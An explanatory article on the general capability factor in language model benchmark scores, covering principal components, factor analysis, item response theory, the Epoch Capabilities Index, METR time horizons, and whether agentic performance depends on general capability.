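# The general capability factor in language model benchmarks and whether agentic performance depends on it

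## How a general factor is found and what it means to load on it

A language model that does well on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually does well on others, even when the tasks look unrelated. A single number per model can therefore summarize much of a large table of scores. That number estimates the model's position on the general capability factor, which is the single dimension that accounts for most of the shared variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. Charles Spearman described a similar pattern in human test scores in 1904, and psychologists developed most of the statistical methods that AI researchers now use to study it in models.

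Models also work as agents, using tools over many steps to complete a task. There are different views on how far a model's performance as an agent depends on its general capability. One is that agentic performance follows general capability closely. In support of this, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) predicted agents' scores from tests in which models take no actions. Another view is that agentic skill is partly a separate dimension, so two models with the same general score can differ as agents. A third is that the general factor is a by-product of how companies develop models. Companies work on many kinds of task at once, so the scores rise together whether or not a single ability lies behind them.

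### From a table of scores to a principal component

The analysis starts from a score matrix, a table with models as rows, benchmarks as columns and a score in each cell. Real matrices have many empty cells. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks but had scores for only 42% of the cells. *One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) took 548 rows from a public leaderboard, counting the same model at different reasoning settings as separate rows, and analysed only the 96 that had scores on all twelve benchmarks in the study. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, instead filled each gap with an estimate from the five most similar models. Both methods have drawbacks. Keeping only complete rows limits the analysis to models that someone ran on every benchmark, and estimates from similar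 models tend to strengthen whatever pattern already dominates the table.

The columns use different scales. Most benchmarks report the percentage of tasks solved, but on GDPval, a test of professional work, judges compare outputs in pairs and each model receives an Elo rating. The researcher therefore standardises every column by subtracting the column's mean from each score and dividing the result by the column's standard deviation. A value of +1 on any benchmark then means one standard deviation above the average model in the table. These values are relative to the models in the table, so a different selection of models would give different values.

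The researcher then calculates the correlation between each pair of columns by multiplying each model's two standardised scores and averaging the products, which gives a number between −1 and 1. Twelve benchmarks make 66 pairs. If every pair correlates positively, the table shows a positive manifold. Krakauer's formal version of the test for a positive manifold also requires each correlation to be calculated from at least five models.

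A principal component is a weighted sum of benchmark scores. The weights of the first component, PC-1, are chosen to capture as much of the variance among models as possible. Larger weights would always increase the variance, so the squares of the weights must add up to 1. The best weights are then the first eigenvector of the correlation matrix, and the variance of the weighted sum is the first eigenvalue. Each standardised benchmark has a variance of 1, so twelve benchmarks have a total variance of 12, and an eigenvalue of 6 would mean that PC-1 accounts for half of it. PC-2 is the weighted sum that captures the most variance while being uncorrelated with PC-1, and the process continues until there are as many components as benchmarks.

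When all benchmarks correlate positively with one another, PC-1 gives every benchmark a positive weight. PC-2 must be uncorrelated with PC-1, so it has to mix positive and negative weights. If agentic benchmarks have positive weights on PC-2 and mathematics benchmarks have negative ones, a model with a high PC-2 score is better at agentic work than at mathematics, relative to its own overall level. This does not mean that skill at one comes at the expense of the other.

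### Twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.79

Take twelve benchmarks and let every pair correlate at 0.79. Since no benchmark differs from any other, the best weights are equal, and for their squares to add up to 1 each must be 1/√12, or 0.29. Every row of the correlation matrix holds a single 1 and eleven entries of 0.79, and the first eigenvalue is the sum of a row:

1 + 11 × 0.79 = 9.69

Divided by 12, that is 81% of the variance. The other eleven eigenvalues are 1 − 0.79 = 0.21 each, which brings the total back to 12. The example is close to life: 0.79 is the mean correlation that Zhu found among twelve real benchmarks, whose first eigenvalue was 9.53. (Zhu's 0.79 is a rank correlation and the eigenvalue comes from ordinary correlations, hence the small gap.)

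A benchmark's loading is the correlation between its scores and the factor. It equals the benchmark's weight times the square root of the factor's eigenvalue, here 0.29 × 3.11 = 0.90. A benchmark "loads on" a factor when this correlation is high. Some authors use "loading" for the raw weight instead. Krakauer, for example, lists loadings of 0.44 to 0.46 for five benchmarks, but these are raw weights. Multiplying them by the square root of that battery's first eigenvalue, which is 4.50, gives correlations of 0.93 to 0.98.

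The square of a loading is the share of a benchmark's variance associated with the factor. Here the loading is 0.90 and its square is 0.81, so the factor leaves 19% of each benchmark's variance unexplained. Suppose scores on one of the twelve benchmarks have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across all models. Among models with the same PC-1 score, the standard deviation would be 15 × √0.19, or about 6.5 points. A gap of seven or eight points between two such models would be ordinary, and it is large enough to change the order of neighbouring models on a leaderboard. A benchmark with a loading of 0.90 is therefore not redundant, and its unexplained variance may be more useful than the explained part to someone choosing between two models of similar general capability.

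The 19% may come from a skill that the other benchmarks do not test, an oddity of the benchmark's format, or chance. A single table of scores is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Factor analysis and the number of factors

Principal component analysis is a way of summarising data, and it makes no distinction between variance that benchmarks share and variance peculiar to one of them. Factor analysis does. It starts from a model of how scores arise, which for one factor is

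score = loading × factor + error

with a separate error term for every benchmark. The factor has to explain the correlations, and everything else goes into the errors. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, points out that principal component analysis amounts to the same equation with all the errors set to zero. If the odd phrasing of one benchmark's instructions trips up some models, factor analysis has somewhere to put the resulting error, while principal component analysis has to count it towards the models' capabilities.

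In the twelve-benchmark example, principal component analysis and factor analysis give similar results. Under a one-factor model, the correlation between two benchmarks is the product of their loadings, so each loading is √0.79, or 0.89, and the variance specific to each benchmark is 21% instead of 19%. Loadings on the component are slightly higher because each benchmark makes up one-twelfth of the sum it is correlated with. Kasper and Ünlü (2013), in *On the Relevance of Assumptions Associated with Classical Factor Analytic Approaches*, ran both methods on simulated educational tests and found that principal component analysis performed surprisingly well compared with the factor models. The choice of method matters more for what one can claim, because a component summarizes the observed scores, while a factor is a hypothesis about an unobserved variable that explains them.

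Twelve benchmarks always yield twelve components, most of which are noise, so the researcher must decide how many to keep. A rule of thumb called the Kaiser criterion keeps every component whose eigenvalue exceeds 1, because such a component accounts for more variance than a single benchmark. But when the sample is small, chance alone pushes some eigenvalues above 1. Parallel analysis, which the psychologist John Horn proposed in 1965, corrects for this. The researcher generates many tables of random numbers the same size as the real one, computes their eigenvalues, and keeps a real component only if its eigenvalue exceeds the 95th percentile of its random counterparts. For 96 models and twelve benchmarks, Zhu obtained thresholds of 1.79 for the first eigenvalue and 1.57 for the second. In the example, the first eigenvalue (9.69) exceeds its threshold and the second (0.21) does not, so parallel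 analysis correctly keeps one factor.

It can also keep one factor when there are two. Suppose that eight of the twelve benchmarks are question-and-answer tests and four are agentic. Within each group the benchmarks correlate at 0.85, and across the groups at 0.70. By construction this table has an agentic dimension. Its eigenvalues hardly show it:

| | All pairs at 0.79 | Two groups: 0.85 within, 0.70 across |
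|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| First eigenvalue | 9.69 | 9.56 |
| Share of variance on PC-1 | 81% | 80% |
| Second eigenvalue | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Threshold for the second eigenvalue, 96 models | 1.57 | 1.57 |

The four agentic benchmarks load 0.85 on PC-1, and the second eigenvalue falls well short of the threshold set by parallel analysis, so an analyst who followed that rule would report a single general factor. Parallel analysis tests whether a further component is larger than chance would produce. A real factor may fail this test when the factors correlate strongly, so failing it does not show that the factor is absent.

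Analysts can describe the two-group table in different ways that reproduce its correlations equally well. One analyst might report two factors, a question-answering factor and an agentic factor, that correlate at 0.82. Another might report a general factor on which all twelve benchmarks load 0.84, plus a small extra factor for each group with loadings of 0.39. Rotation is the choice of axes for a factor solution, and as Kasper and Ünlü note, the data alone do not settle it. A rotation that keeps factors uncorrelated is orthogonal, and one that lets them correlate is oblique. The "loadings" in tables from oblique rotations need care because they are usually regression weights, which, unlike correlations, can exceed 1. Zhu reports one of 1.01.

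### Item response theory

Factor methods want a full table. Item response theory, which grew up in educational testing to compare pupils who had sat different exams, does not. It is a family of statistical models that estimates test-takers' ability and tests' difficulty together on one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, adapted it to 179 language models and 38 benchmarks with only 1,324 scores, fewer than a fifth of the possible cells. Their formula is

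expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

Each model has one capability value, and each benchmark has one difficulty and one slope. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score follows an S-shaped logistic curve, rising towards 100% as capability increases and falling towards zero as it decreases. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores. Two models that share no benchmark can still be placed on the same scale if other models link the benchmarks they took.

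The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's ongoing version of this calculation. It gives each model a single capability score on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4. On WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, which has a steeper slope, the same models should score 25% and 72%. Going from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. The steeper benchmark is therefore very good at separating models near its difficulty, but of little use for separating models far above or below it.

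Other item response models differ in how many parameters they estimate. The simplest, the Rasch model, gives every test the same slope. A three-parameter version adds a floor for guessing, which would be 25% on multiple-choice questions with four options. Multidimensional versions give each test-taker several abilities.

The statistical model behind the ECI assumes a single capability dimension from the start. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that one number cannot really capture a language model's capabilities, and say they chose the simplest formulation to see whether it would be informative. An ECI score is therefore not evidence that one dimension is enough. The way to test that is to examine the residuals, which are the differences between models' actual scores and the scores their general capability predicts. One number is enough if the residuals are small and patternless, but it leaves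 something out if the same models keep beating their predicted scores on the same kind of benchmark.

### Agentic benchmarks and time horizons

An agentic benchmark is a test in which a model takes many steps with tools in an environment, and the score depends on whether the task gets done. Four of them recur in the debate:

- SWE-bench Verified gives the agent a real issue from an open-source Python project. The agent edits the code, and the benchmark then runs tests that it has not seen.
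- Terminal-Bench puts the agent at a computer's command line with a job to do, such as building a program or configuring a server, and checks the result automatically.
- Tau-bench casts the agent as a customer-service representative. It talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes records, and has to keep to the company's written policy.
- OSWorld gives the agent a desktop computer with ordinary applications, which it operates by mouse and keyboard from what is on the screen.

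On a conventional benchmark such as GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, a model gives one response and the grader marks it right or wrong. The boundary between conventional and agentic benchmarks is not sharp. Zhu groups one version of Terminal-Bench with tests of economically valuable work and another, Terminal-Bench Hard, with scientific coding. SWE-bench Verified and much of Terminal-Bench also test programming, so an "agentic" factor based on those two could as easily be a coding factor.

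To do any of these tasks, a model needs a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, keeps its state and turns its outputs into actions. An agentic score therefore measures the model and scaffold together. The leaderboard that Zhu used runs every model in the same setup. Many of the outside results that Ho and colleagues collected used different setups, so some of the variation in those scores comes from the scaffolds.

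The time horizon is a different sort of measure, and it comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR's suite holds about 230 tasks in some 80 families of similar ones. For each task METR either times skilled people or estimates how long they would need. Each model then tries each task, typically eight times, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. As Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the procedure, most models run in METR's own scaffold, with slight changes for OpenAI's o1 and o1-preview. The last step is to fit a logistic curve to the results. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) the formula is

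probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

where σ is the same S-shaped function as in item response theory, t is the human completion time for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon and β is the steepness of its decline as tasks get longer. When t equals h the bracket is zero and the probability is one half.

With natural logarithms and β = 1, the odds of success are h divided by t. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours has odds of 4 to 1 (an 80% chance) on a half-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20% chance) on an eight-hour task. Its 80% horizon is therefore thirty minutes, a quarter of its 50% horizon. A smaller β would widen the gap between the two horizons. These figures don't measure how long the model itself works, and an agent might finish a two-hour task in five minutes.

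METR's formula closely resembles item response theory, with log h as capability and log t as difficulty. But METR takes difficulty from human working time, whereas the ECI infers it from the models' scores, and METR's formula has a slope for each model rather than for each test. Fitting the curve also requires tasks on both sides of the point where the model succeeds half the time. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

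### Correlation, separate variance and cause

Whether general capability "explains" agentic performance can mean several things, and people on different sides of the argument often have different ones in mind.

The claim that agentic performance depends on the general capability factor can mean that agentic scores correlate with it. A loading measures that correlation directly. In the two-group table, the agentic benchmarks load 0.85 on PC-1, which is a sufficient answer if the question is only about correlation.

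It can also mean that agentic scores have no reliable variance of their own. Both sides could be right about the same table, because agentic benchmarks can load highly on the general factor and still share a separate agentic dimension. Looking for that dimension means examining the residuals, the parts of the scores that the general factor doesn't predict. Chance on one benchmark is unrelated to chance on another, so if models that beat their predicted score on Terminal-Bench also tend to beat it on tau-bench, the residuals contain more than chance. A related test is incremental validity, the improvement in prediction from adding a second measure to one already in use. Here, that means testing whether a model's results on other agentic benchmarks help predict its score on a new one once its general score is known.

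A curved relation between general capability and benchmark scores can look like a separate ability in such tests. Suppose a task takes twenty steps and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 36% of such tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes 82%. Accuracy per step might track general capability perfectly, but principal components and ordinary factor models fit straight lines, so they would leave residuals in the task scores that have nothing to do with a second skill. Epoch AI's component analysis partly guards against this by first applying a logit transformation, which spreads out scores near 0% and 100%.

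Finally, it can mean that general capability causes agentic success, which factor analysis alone cannot establish. Krakauer borrows a distinction from the study of human intelligence between the first principal component, which is a statistical regularity, and a single capacity that makes the scores correlate, which is a theory about the cause of that regularity. Other theories also fit. Kearns argues that the dominant factor in benchmark data is largely a stand-in for model size, which would raise scores on many kinds of tests without being an ability. Epoch AI contrasts a "deep" world, where one underlying ability governs performance on superficially unrelated tasks, with a "contingent" world, where developers work on each ability separately and customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look roughly the same in both worlds, but an intervention that made a model better at agentic tasks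 would improve its other abilities only in the deep world.

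## What factor analyses of benchmark scores have found

Factor analyses of benchmark scores have found anywhere from one to eight factors. Researchers disagree much less about the first factor, which usually accounts for between two-thirds and nine-tenths of the variance among models. They mostly disagree about whether the remaining variance contains any other meaningful factors.

### Early studies

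*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) analysed the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of language-model tests. The mean correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers kept three factors, a number they chose with the Hull method, which weighs the fit of each solution against the number of factors it needs. They called the factors comprehension, which covered tasks such as summarising news articles; language modelling, which covered tests of how well a model predicts the next piece of a text; and reasoning, which covered arithmetic problems and pattern puzzles. Together the three factors accounted for 82% of the variance.

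The three-factor model fitted the data poorly. Its comparative fit index, which measures the improvement over assuming that all the tasks are unrelated, was 0.70, whereas researchers usually want at least 0.90. Its root mean square error of approximation was 0.26, whereas they usually want less than 0.08. Burnell and colleagues had expected problems with so few language models, so they also ran a Bayesian factor analysis, which works better with small samples. It sorted the tasks into much the same three groups. The poor fit means that the three factors left sizeable correlations unexplained. This is a reason to distrust the details, but it is not evidence for a single factor.

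Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed a far larger sample in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, with 591 models and twelve tests. They used confirmatory factor analysis, in which the researcher specifies beforehand which tests belong together and then checks whether the data fit that grouping. By Krakauer's account, their general factor explained about 66% of the variance. They preferred to call it achievement rather than intelligence, because it resembled acquired knowledge and they found little sign of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. A figure of 85% is also attributed to Ilić, but it comes from a separate 2023 preprint, cited by Ruan and colleagues, and describes two public leaderboards, not the 591 models.

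Ruan and colleagues analysed 77 base models, which had not yet been trained to follow instructions, from 21 model families. Their eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, arithmetic, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component (PC-1) accounted for nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three together for about 97%. They described PC-1 as general capability, PC-2 as reasoning, with an emphasis on mathematics and code, and PC-3 as mainly programming. Within each family, PC-1 rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training (R² above 0.9). They wanted to use these components to predict other scores, including those of agents, so even a small component was worth keeping if it improved the predictions.

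### Recent studies

These early batteries contained no agentic benchmarks. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) included two in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*. They took the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks from Artificial Analysis, a company that runs a public leaderboard. They then applied principal axis factoring, a form of factor analysis that analyzes only the variance that the benchmarks share. Parallel analysis supported one factor, which accounted for 75% of the total variance.

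The loadings ranged from 0.94 for GPQA Diamond, the hardest subset of GPQA, down to 0.77 for Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult expert questions. The agentic benchmarks Terminal-Bench and tau-bench loaded 0.83 and 0.82. These loadings are below average for the battery but not unusual, since MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, also loaded 0.83.

Haznitrama and colleagues conclude that many current benchmarks measure the same underlying construct, but their data are a weak test of whether agentic skill is a separate factor because only two of the benchmarks are agentic. The general factor leaves about 30% of the variance in Terminal-Bench and about 33% in tau-bench unexplained. Even if the two benchmarks shared all of that remaining variance, the second eigenvalue would be at most about 0.64 (the sum of the unrounded shares), well below the 1 that the Kaiser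 criterion requires.

Maimon and colleagues (2025), in *IQ Test for LLMs*, analysed 60 models on 44 tasks. They used a looser rule for keeping factors and reported eight.

Krakauer found the strongest first component of all. It accounted for 90% of the variance in nineteen models' scores on five widely used benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), GSM8K (school arithmetic), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming problems) and GPQA Diamond. Parallel analysis did not support a second component. In a wider set of eight benchmarks, all 28 pairwise correlations were positive, with a mean of 0.82.

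### Whether the general factor has weakened

Krakauer also divided the models by release date and argued that the general factor rose and then fell. PC-1 accounted for 92% of the variance in the five benchmarks among seven models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among seven released between April and September 2024. Krakauer's explanation is that companies in the earlier period were all training larger models on more data, so scores on every benchmark rose together, and that they then began to specialise, for instance by tuning models for code or letting them reason at length before answering.

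Krakauer's other evidence comes from removing the effect of time. Later models are better at nearly everything, and release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variance in each benchmark. With that trend removed, all the correlations remained positive, but PC-1's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. The share was also 77% in the later period, and Krakauer takes this match as confirmation that 77% is the factor's current strength. The match may be a coincidence, because the detrended figure pools models from every period, including the one in which the share was 92%.

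The fall from 92% to 77% is a difference between two groups of seven models, and Krakauer does not test whether a difference of that size could arise by chance. The fall could also have occurred because, by the middle of 2024, the leading models were close to the maximum score on several of these benchmarks. When every model in a group scores around 90% on a test, small chance differences determine their order, and the test's correlations with other tests fall even if no model has specialised.

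For models released from September 2024 onwards, Krakauer reports that the first component's share of the variance across four benchmarks drops further, to 64%, and that the second eigenvalue is 1.88. The analysis covers four models, and Krakauer treats it as descriptive only. The second eigenvalue is also too high, because four standardised benchmarks have a total variance of 4, and a first component with 64% of it leaves only 1.44 for all the others.

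Krakauer then removed PC-1 from the five benchmark scores. The residuals formed two clusters: MATH with GPQA Diamond (a correlation of 0.59) and GSM8K with HumanEval (0.53). Seven of the ten correlations were negative, including most of those between the clusters. These negative correlations are largely a product of the arithmetic, though Krakauer reads them as a sign of trade-offs, in which models gain in one area at the expense of another. PC-1 in this battery is almost a plain average of the five scores, so once it is removed, each model's five residuals must add up to roughly zero. Five variables with equal variances that always sum to zero have a mean correlation of exactly −0.25, and Krakauer's mean was −0.24. The clusters may well be real, but there is no evidence in these data that getting better at one makes a model worse at the other.

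### Why the number of factors varies

The studies differ in several respects at once:

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Basis for the number of factors | Factors | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Hull method | 3 | 82% for all three |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Specified in advance | A general factor | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Cumulative variance | 3 | 80% for the first, 97% for all three |
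| Maimon and colleagues | 60 | 44 | A looser rule | 8 | |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 75% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Parallel analysis | 1 | 90% |

The number of factors found can depend on the rule for keeping them. When Krakauer added MMLU-Pro to the battery, the second eigenvalue was 1.49, which counts as a second factor under the Kaiser criterion (eigenvalues above 1) but not under parallel analysis, which set the threshold at 1.92. Ruan and colleagues report three components, but the third would fail the Kaiser criterion. With eight benchmarks, a component needs more than 12.5% of the variance to pass, and PC-2 and PC-3 together explain about 17%, so PC-3 explains at most about 9%. A researcher looking for dimensions that clearly exceed chance would drop PC-3, though there might be good reason to keep it for predicting programming scores.

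The factors an analysis can find depend on the benchmarks included, because a separate factor appears only if several tests share something that the rest lack. The language-modelling factor that Burnell and colleagues found depends on four tests of raw text prediction or grammar. Later batteries consist mostly of questions to answer and problems to solve, so they could not produce this factor. The same may be true of other abilities that standard benchmarks neglect. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a set of visual pattern puzzles adapted from Raven's Progressive Matrices, a human intelligence test. Scores on these puzzles correlated at only 0.09 with the models' average on eleven standard benchmarks. Among the six models with scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of abstract visual puzzles, the correlation with that test was 0.87. These samples are tiny, and a correlation of 0.09 among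 ten models is compatible with a fairly strong relationship. Still, a battery with five or six such puzzle tests might well produce a second factor where the standard ten produced one.

The choice of models can also affect which factors emerge. Some of the 29 models in the HELM data had instruction tuning, which is further training to follow instructions, and others did not. Instruction-tuned models tended to score higher on the reasoning factor (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on the language-modelling factor (−0.50), so including both kinds of model helps to separate those two factors. Ruan and colleagues used only base models in their main analysis to avoid this complication, although they report similar results for a separate set of instruction-tuned models.

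Few models have scores on every benchmark, so it is often impossible to change the benchmarks without also changing the models. In Krakauer's data, 22 models had scores on four core benchmarks, and PC-1 accounted for 93% of their variance. Adding GPQA Diamond reduced the sample to 19 models and the share of variance to 90%. Adding MMLU-Pro reduced them further, to nine models and 62%. Because more than half of the remaining models were lost at that last step, it is impossible to tell how much of the drop is due to MMLU-Pro itself.

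### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho and colleagues assumed one factor from the start, so they did not have to decide how many to keep. In their logistic formula, the expected score depends only on the slope multiplied by the gap between capability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves that product unchanged, and so does doubling them all while halving every slope. Infinitely many scales therefore fit the data equally well, and the ECI uses the one that puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. An ECI score of 160 has meaning only relative to those two models, and the scale has no maximum.

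The anchors are fixed, but Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change any other value, including the score of a model that nobody has retested. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to receive a score. Each benchmark has to give results between 0 and 1, which excludes those that use Elo ratings. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a later change to the fitting procedure that gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty and allows direct comparisons between models.

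The top scores on Epoch AI's index have considerable uncertainty. In data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 159.3 to 165.8, and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7, with an interval from 159.0 to 164.9. The highest score on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. At 14 points a year, the width of each interval equals about five months of progress.

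Newer models have since overtaken both. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives GPT-6 Astra 166, Claude Fable 5.1 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol 162. On 23 October, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place, with Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon both at 166. Fable 5.1's two-point rise probably comes from refitting. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, puts the still newer Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at the top in November.

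Epoch AI also calculates separate indices for particular domains, using only the benchmarks in each domain. A mathematics score of 170 means that a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as one would expect from a model with a general ECI of 170. In Lee's comparison, GPT-6 Astra scored 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering. Fable 5.1 scored 167 in software engineering, although its general score was lower than GPT-6 Astra's.

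### Correlations across the whole field

Epoch AI justifies using a single number on the grounds that benchmarks rank models in largely the same order. It calculated rank correlations, which compare the order of the models instead of their exact scores, for every pair among at least 15 benchmarks. The median correlation was 0.73 across all pairs, 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories. A mathematics benchmark and a coding benchmark therefore correlate almost as strongly as two mathematics benchmarks do. The categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", so these medians do not show whether agentic benchmarks correlate more strongly with one another than with other benchmarks.

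Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, and the range of models has a large effect on the result. Epoch AI gives the example of METR's time horizons, which cover models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any benchmark would rank models that far apart in the same order. Fiction.liveBench covers only models released since December 2024, so there is more room for its ranking to differ from those of other benchmarks. Kearns's work is relevant to how closely benchmarks agree when the models are similar in size and date.

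All three views of agentic performance are compatible with a dominant first dimension in data that pool models of many sizes and dates. The HELM study is also consistent with one, although the largest of its three factors accounted for only 33% of the variance. That is the share after rotation, which spreads the variance more evenly among the factors. Before rotation, the first principal component must account for at least 58%. The mean correlation was 0.56, so a sum of the 27 standardised scores with equal weights would capture (1 + 26 × 0.56) / 27 of the variance, and the first principal component by definition captures at least as much as any other weighted sum.

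## The view that agentic performance follows general capability

To fix an issue from SWE-bench Verified, an agent has to understand it, find the code responsible, work out why that code fails, write a change and interpret the test output. Each step takes reading, programming knowledge or reasoning, which ordinary benchmarks measure. The scaffold supports this work, but the model makes the decisions. Even planning and recovering from mistakes, which seem specific to agents, may be ordinary reasoning applied to the agent's own situation. If so, a model that gets better at science questions and mathematics should also become a better agent, without developing a separate skill.

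If this view is correct, scores on tests in which models take no actions should predict agentic scores, even for models that were not used to fit the prediction. In the strict version, a model's position on the general factor is enough to make the prediction. In a looser version, the prediction may require two or three dimensions of non-agentic ability, but agentic work still depends only on abilities that non-agentic tests measure.

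### The observational scaling law

An ordinary scaling law relates a model's error to the compute used to train it. Within one model family, a set of models of different sizes that a company trains in much the same way, the logarithm of the error falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of compute. The line for one family doesn't fit another, because some companies get more capability from the same compute. Most families also have only three to five models, which is too few to fit a reliable curve.

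Ruan and colleagues got around this by putting capability between compute and performance. Their observational scaling law has three parts:

1. A model's scores on standard benchmarks give a short list of numbers, its capability vector S. These are the model's positions on the first few principal components, usually three.
2. Within a family, S grows linearly with the logarithm of training compute: S ≈ θ × log(compute) + ν. Each family has its own θ and ν, which describe how efficiently it turns compute into capability.
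3. Performance on some other task is a sigmoid (S-shaped) function of a weighted sum of S: performance ≈ h × σ(β · S + α). The weights β and the constant α belong to the task and are the same for every family. The ceiling h lies between 0.8 and 1, and in most of their fits it was 1.

Suppose that in one model family, every tenfold increase in compute adds 2 to the weighted sum for a task. A model with a sum of −4 succeeds 2% of the time. Larger models with sums of −2, 0 and 2 succeed 12%, 50% and 88% of the time. Someone who tested only the smallest and largest models might conclude that the skill appeared suddenly, although the underlying capability rose steadily.

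Ruan and colleagues tested the law on tasks with a reputation for such jumps, including three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. They fitted it to weaker models and used it to predict the performance of stronger ones. Its errors were much smaller than those of predictions from compute alone. They published their formulas in advance and later checked them on non-agentic tasks with 20 newly released models, including Llama 3.1 405B, again with good results.

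The third step assumes that β and α don't depend on the family, which is important for agents. It means that two models with the same S should perform equally well on the task, regardless of who trained them or how. Under this law, a company can't make a model a better agent without also changing its scores on standard benchmarks.

### Predicting GPT-4 and Claude 2 as agents

Ruan and colleagues applied the law to AgentBench and AgentBoard, two collections of varied agentic tasks. They used 27 instruction-tuned models with results on at least one of the two, and computed S from seven standard tests: MMLU, GSM8K, HumanEval and four tests of common sense and truthfulness. OpenAI and Anthropic had not disclosed the training compute for GPT-4 and Claude 2, so the researchers skipped the second step and predicted agentic scores directly from S.

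"Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance" fitted a curve relating general capability to scores on each agentic benchmark, setting aside the top-scoring 10% of models to test its predictions. The models set aside were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were accurate even though every model used for fitting scored more than ten points below the ones set aside.

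Extending the curve well beyond the data is a demanding test, but it yielded only three predictions about two models. GPT-4 led on most of the standard tests, so almost any rising curve would have ranked it first as an agent. The predictions therefore mainly tested whether the curve got the size of GPT-4's lead right. The curve also has four or five adjustable numbers (three weights, a constant and sometimes the ceiling), which is a lot to fit to a couple of dozen models.

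The result supports the looser version of the view better than the strict one. Ruan and colleagues predicted agentic scores best with two or three components and somewhat less well with PC-1 alone. Their fit also gave a lot of weight to HumanEval, the programming test.

### Forecasts for January 2026

In February 2025, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast how well the best models would do as agents about a year later. They compared six forecasting methods. Each starts from either a model's release date or its training compute. It then either predicts the benchmark score directly, or first predicts a measure of general capability and uses that to predict the score. The measure is either PC-1 or an Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' responses.

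They tested the methods on 38 models from a public leaderboard with six benchmarks. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then used each method to predict every group after the first, fitting it to all the earlier groups.

They first tested only the last step, predicting a benchmark score from a model's known capability, compute or release date. To avoid circularity, they excluded the predicted benchmark from PC-1. PC-1 had the smallest error, at 0.068, or about 7 percentage points. The error was 0.080 for Chatbot Arena ratings, 0.102 for compute and 0.146 for release date. PC-1's error was less than half that of release date, so the general factor captures considerably more than the tendency of newer models to be better.

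They then tested the full routes on only the leading models of each period:

| Starting point | Straight to the score | Through PC-1 | Through Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 0.125 | 0.082 | 0.095 |
| Training compute | 0.119 | 0.105 | 0.197 |

The six benchmarks in these tests covered instruction following, reasoning puzzles, mathematics, science and general knowledge, and none was agentic. The tests therefore support using PC-1 to predict scores on other benchmarks of these kinds, but using it to predict agentic performance is an extrapolation.

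Pimpale and colleagues predicted Chatbot Arena ratings from release dates, then predicted agentic scores from those ratings. They used ratings instead of PC-1 because nearly every leading model had a rating, while many lacked some of the benchmark scores. The two measures are not interchangeable, since the R² between them was 0.74, which leaves about a quarter of the variance in one unexplained by the other.

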